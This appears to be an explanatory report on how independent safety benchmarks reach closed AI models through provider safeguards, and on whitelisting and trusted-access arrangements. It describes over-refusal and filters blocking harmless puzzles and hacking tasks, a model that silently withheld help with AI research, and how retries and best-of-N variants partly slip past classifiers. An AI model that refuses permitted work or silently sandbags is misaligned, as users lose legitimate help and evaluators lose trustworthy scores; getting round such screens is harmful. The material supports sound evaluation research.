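# Whitelisted Testing Access and Direct Agreements with AI Providers for Independent Safety Benchmarks

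## How a safety benchmark's requests reach a model, and what whitelisting changes

A safety benchmark is a fixed set of prompts that researchers send to an AI model to measure how often it gives harmful help. The prompts might ask for malware or a script for defrauding pensioners. Many of the most capable models are closed, meaning that the company that develops the model, called the provider, keeps it on its own servers and sells access, usually through an API, which lets one program send requests to another. An outside benchmark's prompts therefore have to pass through the provider's defences, which exist partly to catch people who send this kind of prompt. Some evaluators arrange for the provider to mark their account so that the defences let their test traffic through, which is called whitelisting or allowlisting. A direct agreement is a contract or written understanding about what the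 evaluator may test and publish.

A university team might want to send 1,000 harmful prompts to six closed models, including models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. One attempt per prompt on each model takes 6,000 requests. Models do not answer identically each time, so the team may want five replies per prompt from each model, for a total of 30,000 requests.

None of this requires unusual technical access. In *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, Bucknall and Trager (2023) sorted the kinds of access researchers use into sampling, fine-tuning, inspecting a model's internals, modifying them, and background information about the model. They found that basic sampling (sending prompts and collecting replies automatically) was enough for many evaluations at the time, though the researchers they interviewed wanted to move beyond such tests. Any paying customer can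 sample, but the team may not be allowed to send these prompts, and the replies may not come from the model it requested.

The team will use the API because a script can call it, but this narrows what the results describe. In *Testing the Black Box*, Gorijavolu, Madapati and colleagues (2026) tried to test health chatbots in the browser, as patients use them, and ran into terms of service, rate limits and bot detection. They note that an API study can miss account memory and any safety layer specific to the consumer product.

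### One request, layer by layer

Follow one of the 1,000 prompts, a request for working ransomware. Providers differ in the details, but the path is roughly this.

The request arrives with a key that belongs to an account or organisation. OpenAI requires identity or age verification for some accounts, and Anthropic's *Safeguards* help collection includes an article on identity verification. The account also determines which models the team can call. Anthropic's *Covered Models* lists Claude Fable 5.2 as generally available and Claude Mythos 5.2 as open only to approved partners. At this layer the benchmark doesn't look like abuse, because a university with a payment card is an ordinary customer.

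Rate limits cap how many requests or how much text an account can send in a given time. A thousand prompts is not much traffic by commercial standards, so volume alone should rarely draw attention to the team, although OpenAI lists "abnormal usage" among the reasons for an account warning. A smaller, practical problem is that, under the billing rules in Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, a request that a filter stops still counts against the limit.

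The ransomware prompt then goes through a safeguard classifier, a separate model that screens requests or replies for dangerous content. The classifier has only the text to go on, so a test prompt for ransomware looks the same as a real one. On the Fable models, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, classifiers run on every request and cover everything the model reads, including files and search results. Anthropic describes these safeguards as intentionally broad. If the classifier stops the request, the team's script receives a normal response with an HTTP 200 code (the web's signal for success), empty text, a stop reason of "refusal" and, in most cases, a named category such as "cyber" or "bio".

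That is a provider-side block, which is different from a refusal written by the model. A script that only checks for error codes will miss it. Inspect, the testing tool of the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI, a government body), records such a response as a content-filter stop, according to UK AISI's *Fallbacks*, but by default passes it on for scoring like any other output.

If the prompt passes the input check, the model itself answers or declines in ordinary prose. The benchmark is meant to measure this step.

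A classifier may still stop the reply partway through, and Anthropic tells developers to discard whatever text came before the stop. According to OpenAI's *Safety checks*, OpenAI can hold back a streamed reply for a user who may be breaking its policies, run further checks, and then release either the whole reply or nothing.

A flagged request may also go to another, usually less capable model, which is called fallback routing. For offensive cybersecurity requests to the Fable models, the current substitute is Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic switches models automatically in its apps, but API customers have to opt in. The response identifies the model that produced it. In a multi-turn test with fallback on, later turns can go straight to the substitute for about an hour. The team can avoid these substitutions by leaving fallback off and accepting that flagged requests will be blocked.

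Providers also keep records of API use. OpenAI generates abuse-monitoring logs for all API use by default and keeps them for up to 30 days. These logs may contain prompts, replies and classifier outputs. Google keeps Gemini API prompts and outputs for 55 days, according to its *Additional usage policies*. Google Cloud may log prompts when a classifier flags suspicious activity, and keeps those logs for up to 90 days.

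The last layer acts on the account and can do so days after the request. OpenAI sorts requests to GPT-5 and later models by risk. If an organisation's requests repeatedly reach high risk levels, OpenAI returns an error and emails a warning. If those requests continue past a stated period, usually seven days, OpenAI cuts off the organisation's access to the model. A team that spreads its prompts over a fortnight could get the warning in the first week and lose access in the second. OpenAI says its enforcement criteria may change and that it may currently restrict users over suspicious biology or chemistry activity, so the team's ransomware prompt may be less likely to trigger a restriction than its prompts about pathogens.

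According to Anthropic's *Safeguards warnings and appeals*, API warnings depend on thresholds of violating behaviour across the whole API account. A benchmark probably stands out most by this measure, because almost all the prompts its team's account sends are bad, whereas an ordinary business sends some bad prompts among many harmless ones.

### Why providers screen for this traffic

Providers screen requests for ransomware because some of the people who ask for it intend to use it. They also look for patterns of misuse across many requests, and a benchmark's requests resemble those patterns. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of best-of-N jailbreaking, which sends hundreds of slight variations of one prompt in the hope that one gets past the model's safeguards. A careful benchmark that tests each harmful request in several wordings, or samples it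 repeatedly, produces much the same log.

Saying that the work is research doesn't show that it is legitimate, either. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) lists people who repeatedly probe safeguards, coordinate across accounts or "disguise threats as routine research" among the risks that show up only across interactions. To the provider, an honest university team and an attacker with a plausible story can look alike until someone checks who they are.

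Checking by hand is hard at this scale. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) reports 11.4 million banned accounts in the first half of 2026, along with 398,000 appeals and 42,000 reversals. The bans cover consumers as well as developers, and include ordinary reasons such as signing up from an unsupported country, so the figures can't show how many researchers lose accounts. They suggest that automated systems make most of the first decisions, and that a team with a paper deadline can't rely on an appeal.

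### What the usage policies forbid

A usage policy lists what a customer agrees not to do. All three providers forbid harmful uses, such as making malware or weapons. They also restrict attempts to get around their safeguards, a restriction that can affect safety testing.

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* forbids customers from intentionally bypassing its guardrails, "including by instructing the model to produce harmful outputs", without prior authorisation from Anthropic. It gives jailbreaking and prompt injection (hiding instructions in material that the model reads) as examples. A team that sends plain harmful requests and counts the refusals could reasonably argue that it bypasses nothing, but that argument weakens once the benchmark adds jailbreak wordings. The classifier doesn't take the argument into account in any case. The policy also forbids creating multiple accounts to avoid detection,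 so the team can't spread its requests across the students' own accounts for that purpose.

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, prohibit "unsolicited safety testing" and "circumventing our safeguards". They permit "model evaluation and benchmarking", but only within the limits of a passage about training rival models. A benchmark of coding skill easily fits within those limits. A safety benchmark that OpenAI didn't request appears to fall under the ban on unsolicited safety testing, though OpenAI doesn't define "unsolicited". The company can grant exceptions case by case, and each one applies only to the approved partner, use and conditions.

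Providers also restrict how a team can use the replies. Many benchmark teams use a second model to grade answers, and some would like to train that grader on the answers they collect. Anthropic forbids training any AI model on its models' outputs without authorisation. OpenAI forbids using its models' outputs to train models intended as substitutes for its own, even if the outputs came from an evaluation.

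Anthropic's enforcement may include warning a customer or slowing, limiting, suspending or ending its access. Anthropic also states that a real-time block "does not by itself indicate a violation". Google's enforcement steps for the Gemini API are to email the user to understand the use, temporarily limit access, temporarily suspend it and, as a last resort, close access to the API and other Google services.

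If the university runs the benchmark under an OpenAI organisation that other laboratories share, they also lose access when OpenAI cuts it off. OpenAI lets developers attach a safety identifier to each end user's requests so that it can block one user without blocking the rest. But it says that it cannot currently unblock an identifier, and that it can still cut off the whole organisation after repeated violations.

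A reseller is another party that can restrict testing. OpenRouter offers many providers' models through one service, and its *Red Teaming* policy forbids customers from red-teaming (deliberate adversarial testing) without prior approval. Customers who test without approval risk bans from a provider or from the whole platform.

### Whitelisting as a set of switches

Each layer of the request path appears to have its own controls, so whitelisting an account may change one layer and leave the others as they were.

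| Layer | What permission can change | What it leaves in place |
|---|---|---|
| Account | Which models the organisation can call | Classifiers on those models |
| Rate limits | How fast the team can send requests | Every check on content |
| Input and output classifiers | Blocks in a named field, on named models | Blocks in other fields and on other models |
| Fallback routing | Whether a flagged request goes to a substitute | Whether the classifier flags it |
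| Logging | Whether the provider stores prompts and replies | Classifiers and account penalties |
| Account review | Whether flagged traffic leads to a warning or suspension | Whether a given request gets through |

If a provider promises not to suspend the university team, the team keeps its account, but the classifier still blocks the ransomware prompt and the team gets an empty response. OpenRouter's approval, as described, seems to work this way. OpenRouter coordinates with providers so that they do not flag the customer's account, but it doesn't promise that anyone will make a classifier less strict.

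If the provider loosens its classifiers instead, the permission is likely to be narrow. Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program, which gives vetted users looser cybersecurity safeguards, covers Claude Opus 5 but not the newer Opus 5.5, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*. Biology has a separate programme. If a benchmark mixes malware, pathogens, fraud and self-harm, permission in one field would let through only some of the prompts on some of the models, and the team would then be comparing scores obtained under different conditions.

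Neither permission gives a team access to a model that the provider has withheld. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 share one underlying model, with additional safeguards on Fable, but Anthropic handles access to Mythos separately. A team could have both permissions for its Fable account and still be unable to send prompts to Mythos.

The switches aren't always independent, and looser filters sometimes come with more logging. On Google Cloud, customers who use certain Claude models inside the Cyber Verification Program come under stricter monitoring, with all prompts and replies logged for up to 30 days. Ordinary use of the same Claude Opus and Sonnet models doesn't bring this monitoring. Google's own Gemini 4 Argon has a "Cyber Permissive" version that also carries special logging rules. A provider that blocks fewer requests will understandably want to monitor more closely, so an evaluator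 may not be able to get both loose filters and complete privacy.

### Zero data retention

Privacy is the setting that evaluators most easily mistake for permission to test. Anthropic's *API and data retention* defines zero data retention to mean that Anthropic does not store prompts or replies at rest after returning the response. A benchmark team has good reason to want this, because a test set loses its value if its prompts leak.

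But a classifier doesn't need a stored copy, because it checks the request while it is in memory. OpenRouter warns its customers that prompts can trigger a flag even with full zero data retention. Anthropic keeps classifier results under zero data retention arrangements so that it can enforce its policy. For its most capable models, Anthropic offers zero data retention only to some organisations, and says the arrangement affects "only the retention and review of stored data", while classifiers and enforcement continue to apply to all traffic.

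The exceptions to zero data retention particularly affect safety benchmarks. Under any arrangement, Anthropic may keep inputs and outputs for up to two years if its automated systems flag a session, and almost all of a safety benchmark's prompts are the kind those systems are designed to flag. Anthropic's batch service, which is well suited to sending thousands of prompts at once, stores data for 29 days and isn't eligible for zero data retention.

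OpenAI has begun to close a monitoring gap that favours testers. In August 2026, it said its existing safety systems for zero-retention customers judge each interaction separately, so 1,000 harmful prompts can look like 1,000 unrelated events. That month it previewed Private Safety Processing, in which automated systems look for patterns across related interactions while the content stays in storage the customer controls or under the customer's encryption keys. OpenAI staff see only the type and severity of an alert, but that is enough to start enforcement. OpenAI was then testing the system with early customers and planned to start the rollout in September. Its developer documentation still lists plain zero data retention as a separate option.

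### Who asks, and what providers leave undocumented

Several kinds of evaluator want these settings changed. An academic group, like the university team, runs a benchmark mainly to publish the results and often starts with an ordinary account. A nonprofit evaluator such as METR tests models as its main work. An industry consortium such as MLCommons maintains shared benchmarks, and its members may include AI companies. A government institute, such as the UK's, tests on behalf of a state. A commercial tester sells red-teaming to clients, who may include the providers. The applicant's identity matters because OpenAI considers both the partner and the proposed use when deciding whether to grant an exception, and Anthropic may adjust its use restrictions in contracts with certain government customers.

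Public documentation covers what a blocked request looks like and how long data stays in storage well, but gives little detail on how whitelisting works inside the provider. Anthropic says that it factors "account trust signals" into its safeguards on Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 but doesn't list them, so two accounts might get different treatment for the same ransomware prompt and neither account holder would know why. OpenAI gives no figure for its "high thresholds". The providers' general policies and developer guides don't make clear whether a permission attaches to a key, a project or a whole organisation. They also don't make clear whether a loosened classifier stops running or keeps running silently and feeds the account review. If it keeps running, the university team could lose its account days after a run that went smoothly.

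## What happens when a benchmark runs without an arrangement

A team needs an arrangement if the provider would otherwise stop too many of its requests for it to answer its research question. The share of requests stopped varies widely. In one large coding study, safety systems intervened in about 1% of trials, while on a set of hacking challenges one model refused every time. Providers don't publish enough for the university team to predict its own figure, so the best guide is the experience of researchers who have already run tests from ordinary accounts.

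### A coding benchmark from an ordinary account

Davidovich, Amar and colleagues (2026) counted these interventions carefully in *Permission Denied*, although they designed the study to measure how much worse coding agents perform under a company's security restrictions. (A coding agent is a model combined with a program that lets it run commands and edit files.) They ran 12 agents on the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1, a benchmark of command-line work, under three levels of restriction, including none. Each agent attempted each task three times per level, for 801 trials per agent and 9,612 in all. Their organisation had not enrolled in OpenAI's trusted-access programme for cybersecurity, which gives vetted users looser safeguards, so OpenAI screened their requests like any ordinary customer's.

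The providers' safety systems flagged 98 trials and ended 73 of them. GPT-5.6 Sol had 43 of the flagged trials, Claude Opus 5 had 39, and three other Claude models had the remaining 16. The other seven of the 12 agents had none.

What happened after a flag depended partly on the agent's software. When OpenAI cut off a reply, its Codex program reconnected and tried again. 25 of the 43 flagged trials then ran to the end, and 23 of those passed. Refusals from Anthropic were not retried, so all 55 flagged trials on Claude models stopped there. OpenAI's filter was also partly random, stopping some attempts at a task and letting identical ones through. A benchmark script that retries will therefore tend to lose fewer prompts than one that doesn't.

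The flags depended on the content of the tasks. All 98 came from 16 of the 89 tasks, and 48 came from just four. A task called "vulnerable-secret" set off both companies' filters at every level of restriction, while a protein-design task set off only Anthropic's. Davidovich and colleagues also checked whether tighter restrictions led to more flags, since an agent that keeps retrying a forbidden action might look like an attacker. They counted 28 flagged trials with no restrictions, 41 at the middle level and 29 at the strictest, which doesn't support the idea.

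The effect on scores was small. With no restrictions in place, the five affected agents ran 1,335 trials, and 18 failed because of an intervention. The worst-affected agent lost 6 of its 267 trials, so the filters lowered each agent's success rate by at most 2.2 percentage points, and possibly less, because some of the stopped trials might have failed anyway. An ordinary account was good enough for the researchers' purpose. They kept every flagged trial in their results, reasoning that a company using the same agent would run into the same filters.

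An ordinary account may still not be good enough for a safety benchmark. Terminal-Bench is a general coding benchmark, and the 2.2-point figure is low largely because 73 of its 89 tasks never set off a filter. On the "vulnerable-secret" task, the five affected agents had 18 of their 45 trials flagged. Almost all of the university team's 1,000 prompts are requests for something harmful, so the team has to measure the effect on its own set.

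### Answers from a substitute model

Claude Fable 5 had only seven flagged trials in that study, partly because another model answered some of its requests. Davidovich and colleagues had switched on fallback routing to match the product that companies deploy. Claude Opus 4.8 handled 29.9% of all requests. It wrote every reply in 12.9% of Fable 5's 801 trials and some of the replies in another 14.7%. The combined 27.6% is higher than the 20.9% that Anthropic reports for the same benchmark, but the two figures may not be strictly comparable, since two-thirds of the 801 trials ran under restrictions.

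Fallback doesn't guarantee an answer, either. On the protein-design task, Opus 4.8 took over every request and then refused as well.

Averages from ordinary use are a poor guide to how often a benchmark will trigger fallback. Artificial Analysis (2026), which ranks models on a composite of ten tests, recorded fallback on about 8% of tasks when it tested Fable 5 in June, mostly on science questions. Anthropic reported it in fewer than 5% of sessions. Difficult science questions are more common in a benchmark than in the average customer's conversation, and a safety benchmark also contains far more material that looks dangerous.

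Scoring the same run in two ways makes the size of the problem clearer. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) reports that counting every task that used a fallback as a failure lowers the model's score on Terminal-Bench 2.1 from 85.02% to 79.03%. On SRE Bench, where fallback models helped with 195 of 262 tasks, the score falls from 22.90% to 10.69%. The gap was larger still for the earlier Fable 5 on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that Vals AI's score for that model fell from 93.18% to 55.56%, which moved it from second place to 94th. Neither score measures how much science Fable 5 knows, because the higher one includes answers by Opus 4.8 and the lower one counts every question the filter stopped as a wrong answer.

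Fallback can distort a safety benchmark more than a science test, because the prompts most likely to go to the substitute model are the ones the team most wants to test. If the team leaves fallback on, its results for bioweapons or malware might mostly describe an older model. Turning fallback off produces blocks instead, which the team can at least count.

For a short time, evaluators could not count how often one of Fable 5's safeguards triggered. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards*, a forum post, objected that the model withheld some help with frontier AI development without telling the user, even though Anthropic already used a visible fallback for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry. Anthropic later changed the safeguard to trigger a fallback to an Opus model and recorded the change in Fable 5's system card (the safety document published with the model). Before this change,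 a team measuring help with AI research could have recorded a deliberately weakened answer as the model's best effort.

### Hacking challenges and harmless puzzles

Refusals can badly distort scores on cybersecurity benchmarks. *Beyond Success Rate* (Kassianik, Nelson and Singer, 2026) tested several models on Cybench, a set of 39 challenges in which an agent breaks into a practice system to find a hidden string. Each model attempted each challenge three times, for a total of 117 runs per model. GPT-5.6 Sol refused 106 of them and solved 9.4% of the challenges. Claude Fable 5 refused all 117 before running any commands. GPT-5.5, an older model than Sol, refused only seven and solved 94.1%. Anyone who read those scores as measures of hacking ability would wrongly conclude that OpenAI's newer model was far worse at hacking than its older one.

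The researchers then repeated the test after their account passed the first tier of OpenAI's verification, around 20 July, and Sol solved 87.2%. They call the comparison observational because they did not hold everything else constant. Some other difference between the runs probably affected the scores too, since Sol's score on a set of defensive security investigations fell from 91.4% to 78.8% after verification, and it's hard to see why permission to attack would make a model worse at defence. Still, the rise of almost 78 points is far larger than that fall, and Sol refused 106 times on the first attempt, which leaves little doubt that refusals were holding it back.

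Kassianik and colleagues count provider blocks and the model's own refusals together. Their results show that a benchmark's subject is at best a rough predictor of blocks and refusals. In the first round of defensive investigations, which also concerned break-ins and ransomware, Sol refused none of 93 runs and Fable 5 refused five.

Providers' filters can block harmless prompts just as heavily. *EnigmaForge* (Eisner, 2026) presents a benchmark of logic puzzles hidden in invented letters, receipts and logbooks. In a typical puzzle, the model must work out which crate belongs to whom. The provider's filter blocked Claude Fable 5.1 on 585 of 600 attempts. The model scored between 0.91 and 1.00 on the 14 puzzles it answered, but its score on the main leaderboard is 0.023 because missing answers count as zero. Eisner flags that figure as a lower bound and argues that evaluators should report blocks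 as missing data. The filter on Claude Opus 5 blocked all 120 puzzles written in formal notation but let through some of those written as prose, while Claude Haiku 4.5 had no trouble with either format.

Filters at other companies also catch harmless text. In *Playing log(N)-Questions over Wikipedia Abstracts* (2026), Z.ai rejected every prompt that contained 1,024 encyclopedia abstracts as "potentially unsafe or sensitive content". Moonshot blocked seven of eight games of the same size. The error messages didn't identify the offending passage, so the researchers searched for it by repeatedly splitting Moonshot's blocked prompts. One prompt had passed twice before Moonshot blocked it ten times in a row, so the researchers treated a prompt as blocked after a single block but required three passes in a row to treat it as allowed. A team that tries each prompt only once may get a different list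 of blocked prompts the next day.

### How to score a blocked prompt

A blocked request makes a model look safe on a safety benchmark, whereas it would make the model look incompetent on a test of ability. This may be why evaluators are quicker to accept a block as a genuine result on safety benchmarks.

In January 2025, OpenAI gave invited researchers at two Spanish universities access to a test version of o3-mini before its release, but left its filters on. *Early External Safety Testing of OpenAI's o3-mini* (Arrieta, Ugarte and colleagues, 2025) used an automated tool to write 10,080 unsafe prompts in 14 categories, such as terrorism and self-harm. The API rejected 4,491 of them (about 45%) as policy violations, apparently before they reached the model, and the researchers scored those rejections as safe. They then checked by hand the replies that their automated grader had marked as unsafe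 or uncertain, and confirmed 87 as unsafe, which is 0.9% of all the prompts, or 1.6% of those the API did not reject.

The team acknowledged that it had tested OpenAI's whole system rather than the model in isolation, and that it had no control over this. It didn't know whether OpenAI would keep the filter for the public release, and recommended rerunning the rejected prompts if it didn't. The filter may also partly explain why o3-mini seemed safer than earlier models. On the first 3,780 prompts, the tool found 49 unsafe replies from o3-mini before the manual check, compared with 166 from GPT-4 in earlier work. But the API stopped 2,034 of those prompts as policy violations when the team tested o3-mini, while the earlier models' tests had produced no policy violations.

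The university team would face the same choice. Suppose a provider blocks 300 of the team's 1,000 prompts, and the model gives unsafe replies to 70 of the other 700. The unsafe rate depends on how the team treats the 300 blocked prompts.

| Treatment of the 300 blocks | Calculation | Unsafe rate | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count them as safe | 70 of 1,000 | 7% | How often does the public service give an unsafe reply to this set of prompts? |
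| Exclude them | 70 of 700 | 10% | How often does the model give an unsafe reply to a prompt that gets past the filter? |
| Count them as unsafe | 370 of 1,000 | At most 37% | How bad could the model be on the whole set with the filter removed? |

The 10% matches the model's own unsafe rate only if the model would have answered the blocked prompts unsafely as often as the rest. It might not have, because a filter that works at all should be blocking the more dangerous prompts. The model might well refuse the most blatant of these by itself, so its own rate could be above or below 10%. Assuming its replies to the other 700 prompts would stay the same, the rate would be 7% if it refused all 300 blocked prompts, 16% if it answered 90 of them unsafely, and 37% if it answered all of them unsafely. The team can say only that the rate without the filter is between 7% and 37%.

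A block partway through a reply gives slightly more information than a block on the prompt, because it shows that the model had started writing. But filters often stop harmless text, so the team can't assume that the unfinished reply was dangerous.

The gap between the lowest and highest possible rates equals the share of prompts blocked, here 30 percentage points. If the provider had blocked only 10 of the 1,000 prompts, the gap would be one point and the scoring rule would hardly matter. *Harm or Humor* (2026), which tests whether models recognise harmful jokes, counted each empty or blocked response as a "harmful" label, but this had little effect because such responses made up well under 1% of the samples.

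In *BioDisclose*, Zhu, Liu and Gu (2026) sent five models 480 prompts requesting dangerous biological knowledge under a pretext, such as writing a dissertation chapter or reconstructing a historical record. They sorted the outcomes into ordinary replies, refusals written by the model and blocks by the provider. Only GPT-5.6 Sol had blocks, on 93 prompts. It gave detailed technical answers to 103.

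In their main results, Zhu and colleagues count a block as a refusal because the user receives nothing, which gives Sol a disclosure rate of 21.5%. With the blocked prompts excluded, the rate is 26.6%. They don't report the worst case, in which Sol would have answered all 93 blocked prompts in detail, but their counts put it at 196 out of 480, or 40.8%. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had no blocks, gave detailed answers to 36.7%. Sol as offered to the public therefore disclosed less than Gemini on these prompts, but these data aren't enough to determine whether the model behind Sol's filter is more cautious than Gemini.

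The researchers could calculate the second rate only because they had recorded the blocks separately. *UniSAFE* (2026), a safety benchmark for models that handle both text and images, likewise distinguishes refusals by the system from refusals by the model. *Do LLMs Follow Their Own Rules?* (2026) counts blocks by Microsoft's Azure filter as refusals but flags each one so that others can count them differently later. Either method adds almost no work during the run, and the distinction may be impossible to recover if the script saves only a final "safe" label.

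### Losing the account

The team loses one answer when a provider blocks a request, but it can lose every remaining answer from that provider if the provider suspends its account. Only about 1% of trials in the coding study set off a flag, but a set of harmful prompts would probably set off far more, so the study offers little reassurance about the risk of suspension.

Evaluators seldom report their suspensions publicly, so it's hard to know how often they happen. A mistaken suspension can affect an entire organisation, as one ordinary company found in April 2026 when Anthropic cut off its more than 60 accounts, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic nuked a company's access to Claude*. The company complained publicly that it had received no explanation and could appeal only through an online form. Anthropic restored the service, apparently because an automated system had made an error.

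Few appeals to Anthropic succeed, so the team should prepare for a suspension before the run begins. It should send the prompts in random order, so that the answers collected before a suspension are still a fair sample of the whole set. Working through one category at a time could leave it with complete results on fraud and none on biology. It should also save each reply as it arrives. It could run the benchmark from a separate organisation account, openly registered in the university's name, so that a suspension might not affect other laboratories at the university. Unlike spreading the prompts over several accounts, this isn't an attempt to avoid detection.

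### When the public route is enough

The public route is the path a request takes from an account with no special permission, and for some questions it is the only correct one. If the team wants to know what a customer can get from the deployed product, the filters are part of what it is measuring, so it should count blocks as safe outcomes and report the 7%. Whitelisting would distort this measurement because ordinary customers don't have it. A regulator asking whether a teenager can get self-harm instructions from a service would also want the public route.

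When a team is studying the model itself, blocked prompts are missing data. For example, the team might want to know how the model behaves when a harmful prompt slips past the filter, or whether a new training method has made it more cautious. Whether the team needs an arrangement depends on how many prompts are blocked.

A small pilot can help the team decide. It could send 100 randomly chosen prompts several times each, with fallback off. If the provider blocks none of them, the block rate for the full set is probably below 3%. The team can then compare the likely block rate with the score differences it hopes to report. A 3% block rate leaves up to three points of doubt about a model's score, which is tolerable if the models differ by 20 points but not if they differ by two. The team should also check each category separately, since a 3% overall rate could mean 30% in a biology section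 that makes up a tenth of the set.

A pilot can't show whether the account will survive the full run, because penalties build up over time, and its results won't stay accurate for long. Mercor's *Fable 5 is back. Here's what changed* compares two releases of Claude Fable 5 that had the same name, the second with added safeguards. The model's score for diagnosing faults in running software fell from 69.67% to 50.33%, while its score for integration work fell by only two points. A team that publishes a single set of results can deal with this by giving its test dates, but a team that wants to track a model family for several years has a stronger reason to seek an arrangement, because on the public route it can't easily tell a change in the model from a change in the filters.

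Some benchmarks need an arrangement even if none of their prompts would be blocked. The ARC Prize Foundation keeps part of its abstract reasoning test private. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that the foundation declined to run that part on Fable 5 because Anthropic required all users to let it keep prompts and replies for 30 days. A safety team with a secret test set would have the same worry about leaks, and its prompts would be more likely to attract human review.

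The terms of service also apply to testing through public access. OpenAI's ban on unsolicited safety testing covers even prompts that its filters allow, so a pilot with no blocks shows that the team can collect its data, but not whether the terms permit it.

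## Routes to permission, from an application form to a contract

A benchmark team can ask for permission in several ways, from an email to a negotiated contract. The easier routes mostly provide money or protect the account, and few get a blocked prompt through, so a team should work out what it needs before applying. Suppose two of the university team's six models are from OpenAI, two from Anthropic, one from Google and one from a smaller company.

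### Approval through a reseller

The route that takes the least work is to email OpenRouter, a reseller that forbids red-teaming without prior approval. OpenRouter asks for a description of the research, the models and providers to be tested, the types of adversarial technique, and the expected timeline. Approval generally takes five business days and is at OpenRouter's discretion.

The university team would have to ask for permission even if its benchmark contained no jailbreaks. OpenRouter's definition of red-teaming includes any attempt to make a model behave in ways that violate its terms of service, which seems to cover a plain request for ransomware.

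One email to OpenRouter could cover all six models, if it carries them, but the approval depends on the providers' cooperation. Under OpenRouter's enterprise terms, each provider keeps sole control over access to its model, and a customer who loses access has to resolve it with that provider. The filters also stay on. OpenAI grants exceptions only to a named partner for a named use, so the team should ask OpenRouter to confirm in writing which providers have agreed to the tests. For the smaller company, which may have no programme of its own, going through OpenRouter could be the only practical route short of a contract.

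### Credits for researchers

OpenAI and Anthropic both run researcher access programmes. The name suggests special access, but what successful applicants get is free API credit.

OpenAI offers researchers up to $1,000 in credits, which they can spend on any of its publicly available models within a year. According to OpenAI's *Researcher Access Program FAQ*, applicants must be affiliated with a university or other research organisation, or work for a nonprofit that does research. They must also be in a country where OpenAI offers its API. OpenAI reviews applications in March, June, September and December, and successful applicants receive their credits about four to six weeks later. If the lead researcher moves to another university, the credits don't transfer.

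The university team wants 10,000 replies from its two OpenAI models, so $1,000 comes to 10 cents a reply. That is probably plenty for short answers but not for long agent runs.

A team that receives credits still can't be sure it may run the benchmark. OpenAI lists misuse and red-teaming among the topics it wants to fund, but it holds grant recipients to its usage policies, which now prohibit unsolicited safety testing. The programme's terms don't confirm that funding a test counts as soliciting it, though a team could argue that it does. OpenAI tells researchers who lose their accounts to appeal through the help centre. It is safer to describe the benchmark fully in the application and ask for an explicit exception.

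According to Anthropic's *What is the External Researcher Access Program?*, the programme offers $1,000 in credits for work on AI safety and alignment topics that the company considers a high priority. Anthropic reviews applications on the first Monday of each month, sometimes receives thousands in a week, and doesn't reply to rejected applicants. The programme excludes unreleased models and doesn't exempt red-teamers from the usage policy or the usual penalties.

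Anthropic offers red-teamers two alternatives. In one, a researcher who already works closely with an Anthropic employee can ask that employee to start an internal approval process. If the request is approved, Anthropic labels the account. A team that knows nobody at Anthropic can't apply for the label. This is effectively whitelisting, but Anthropic doesn't explain what the label changes. It describes the label in answer to a question about how to avoid flags, so the label probably protects the account from penalties and may leave the classifiers running.

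The other alternative is Anthropic's bug bounty for model safety, which rewards jailbreaking research. It is better suited to a team that wants to report particular weaknesses than to one that wants to publish how often a model fails.

Google's programmes offer even less for this purpose. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) compares the sources of support behind 12 African evaluation projects. It lists Google's cloud research credits, its academic programme for the open Gemma models, and its share in funding a dataset charity. The cloud credits expire each cycle, and researchers have to compete for them again. The comparison includes no Google programme that exempts testers from the usage rules, so the university team would have to ask Google directly about an exemption.

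None of the programmes that Adan and colleagues examined renews automatically, which is awkward for a benchmark that has to test each new model. They also found that the commercial programmes had no public rules on what researchers may publish, although OpenAI's application page refers applicants to a sharing and publication policy. The team should read that policy before applying.

An award can also stall inside the university. Lavinda (2026), in *After the Award*, compared the public terms of ten academic access programmes and found that six didn't state how long access would last. Lavinda also followed one award of 25 seats at a US university, whose rules required staff to contact the IT department before acquiring even free AI tools. Eighteen days after the request, Lavinda, the researcher waiting for the answer, had received only an automated ticket. A single case can't show how common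 such delays are, but there is no harm in a team writing to its IT department on the same day it writes to the provider.

### Trusted access for cybersecurity

Trusted-access programmes loosen the filters for vetted users in one field. The largest are for cybersecurity. OpenAI's programme, Daybreak, has two tiers, and Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program has had three since October 2026.

| Tier | Who may apply | Target time for a decision | Work it is meant for |
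|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Daybreak Blue | Individuals and organisations | None given | Defence, such as malware analysis and checking patches |
| OpenAI Daybreak Red | Organisations | None given | Authorised penetration testing and exploit development |
| Anthropic Defense Access | Individuals and organisations | Two days | Defence, such as malware analysis and incident response |
| Anthropic Red Team Access | Organisations, for up to 75 users | Two weeks, but currently longer | Authorised penetration testing and exploit development |
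| Anthropic Specialized Access | Organisations, for up to 25 users | None | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids |

To get Blue access, an individual needs a paid plan, a physical security key and a verified identity. OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding* describes a longer process for organisations. The owner of the organisation's API account applies and completes a business identity check if OpenAI asks for one, and OpenAI then decides whether the organisation is suitable. For Red, the owner has to go through an OpenAI account representative, whom a small university team may not have. Neither tier is open in every region, and buying an OpenAI contract doesn't guarantee approval for either.

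According to Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, universities may apply as organisations. An applicant for the Defense tier verifies its identity, describes its security work and attests to certain security controls, including replacing its API keys at least every seven days. On 15 December 2026, Anthropic will stop accepting ordinary API keys for this tier, so a benchmark script will need another way to sign in.

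Red Team Access requires evidence that an academic group would find hard to produce. An in-house red team, for example, must document its organisation's security programme. It must also show that its members hold offensive security certifications, have published relevant work, or have written an internal test report. The other applicants Anthropic describes are testing firms and government red teams. A benchmark group could try to apply as its university's in-house red team, but it would struggle to justify that if it has never tested the university's systems. Specialized Access is even harder to get, because Anthropic reviews each application together with the US government.

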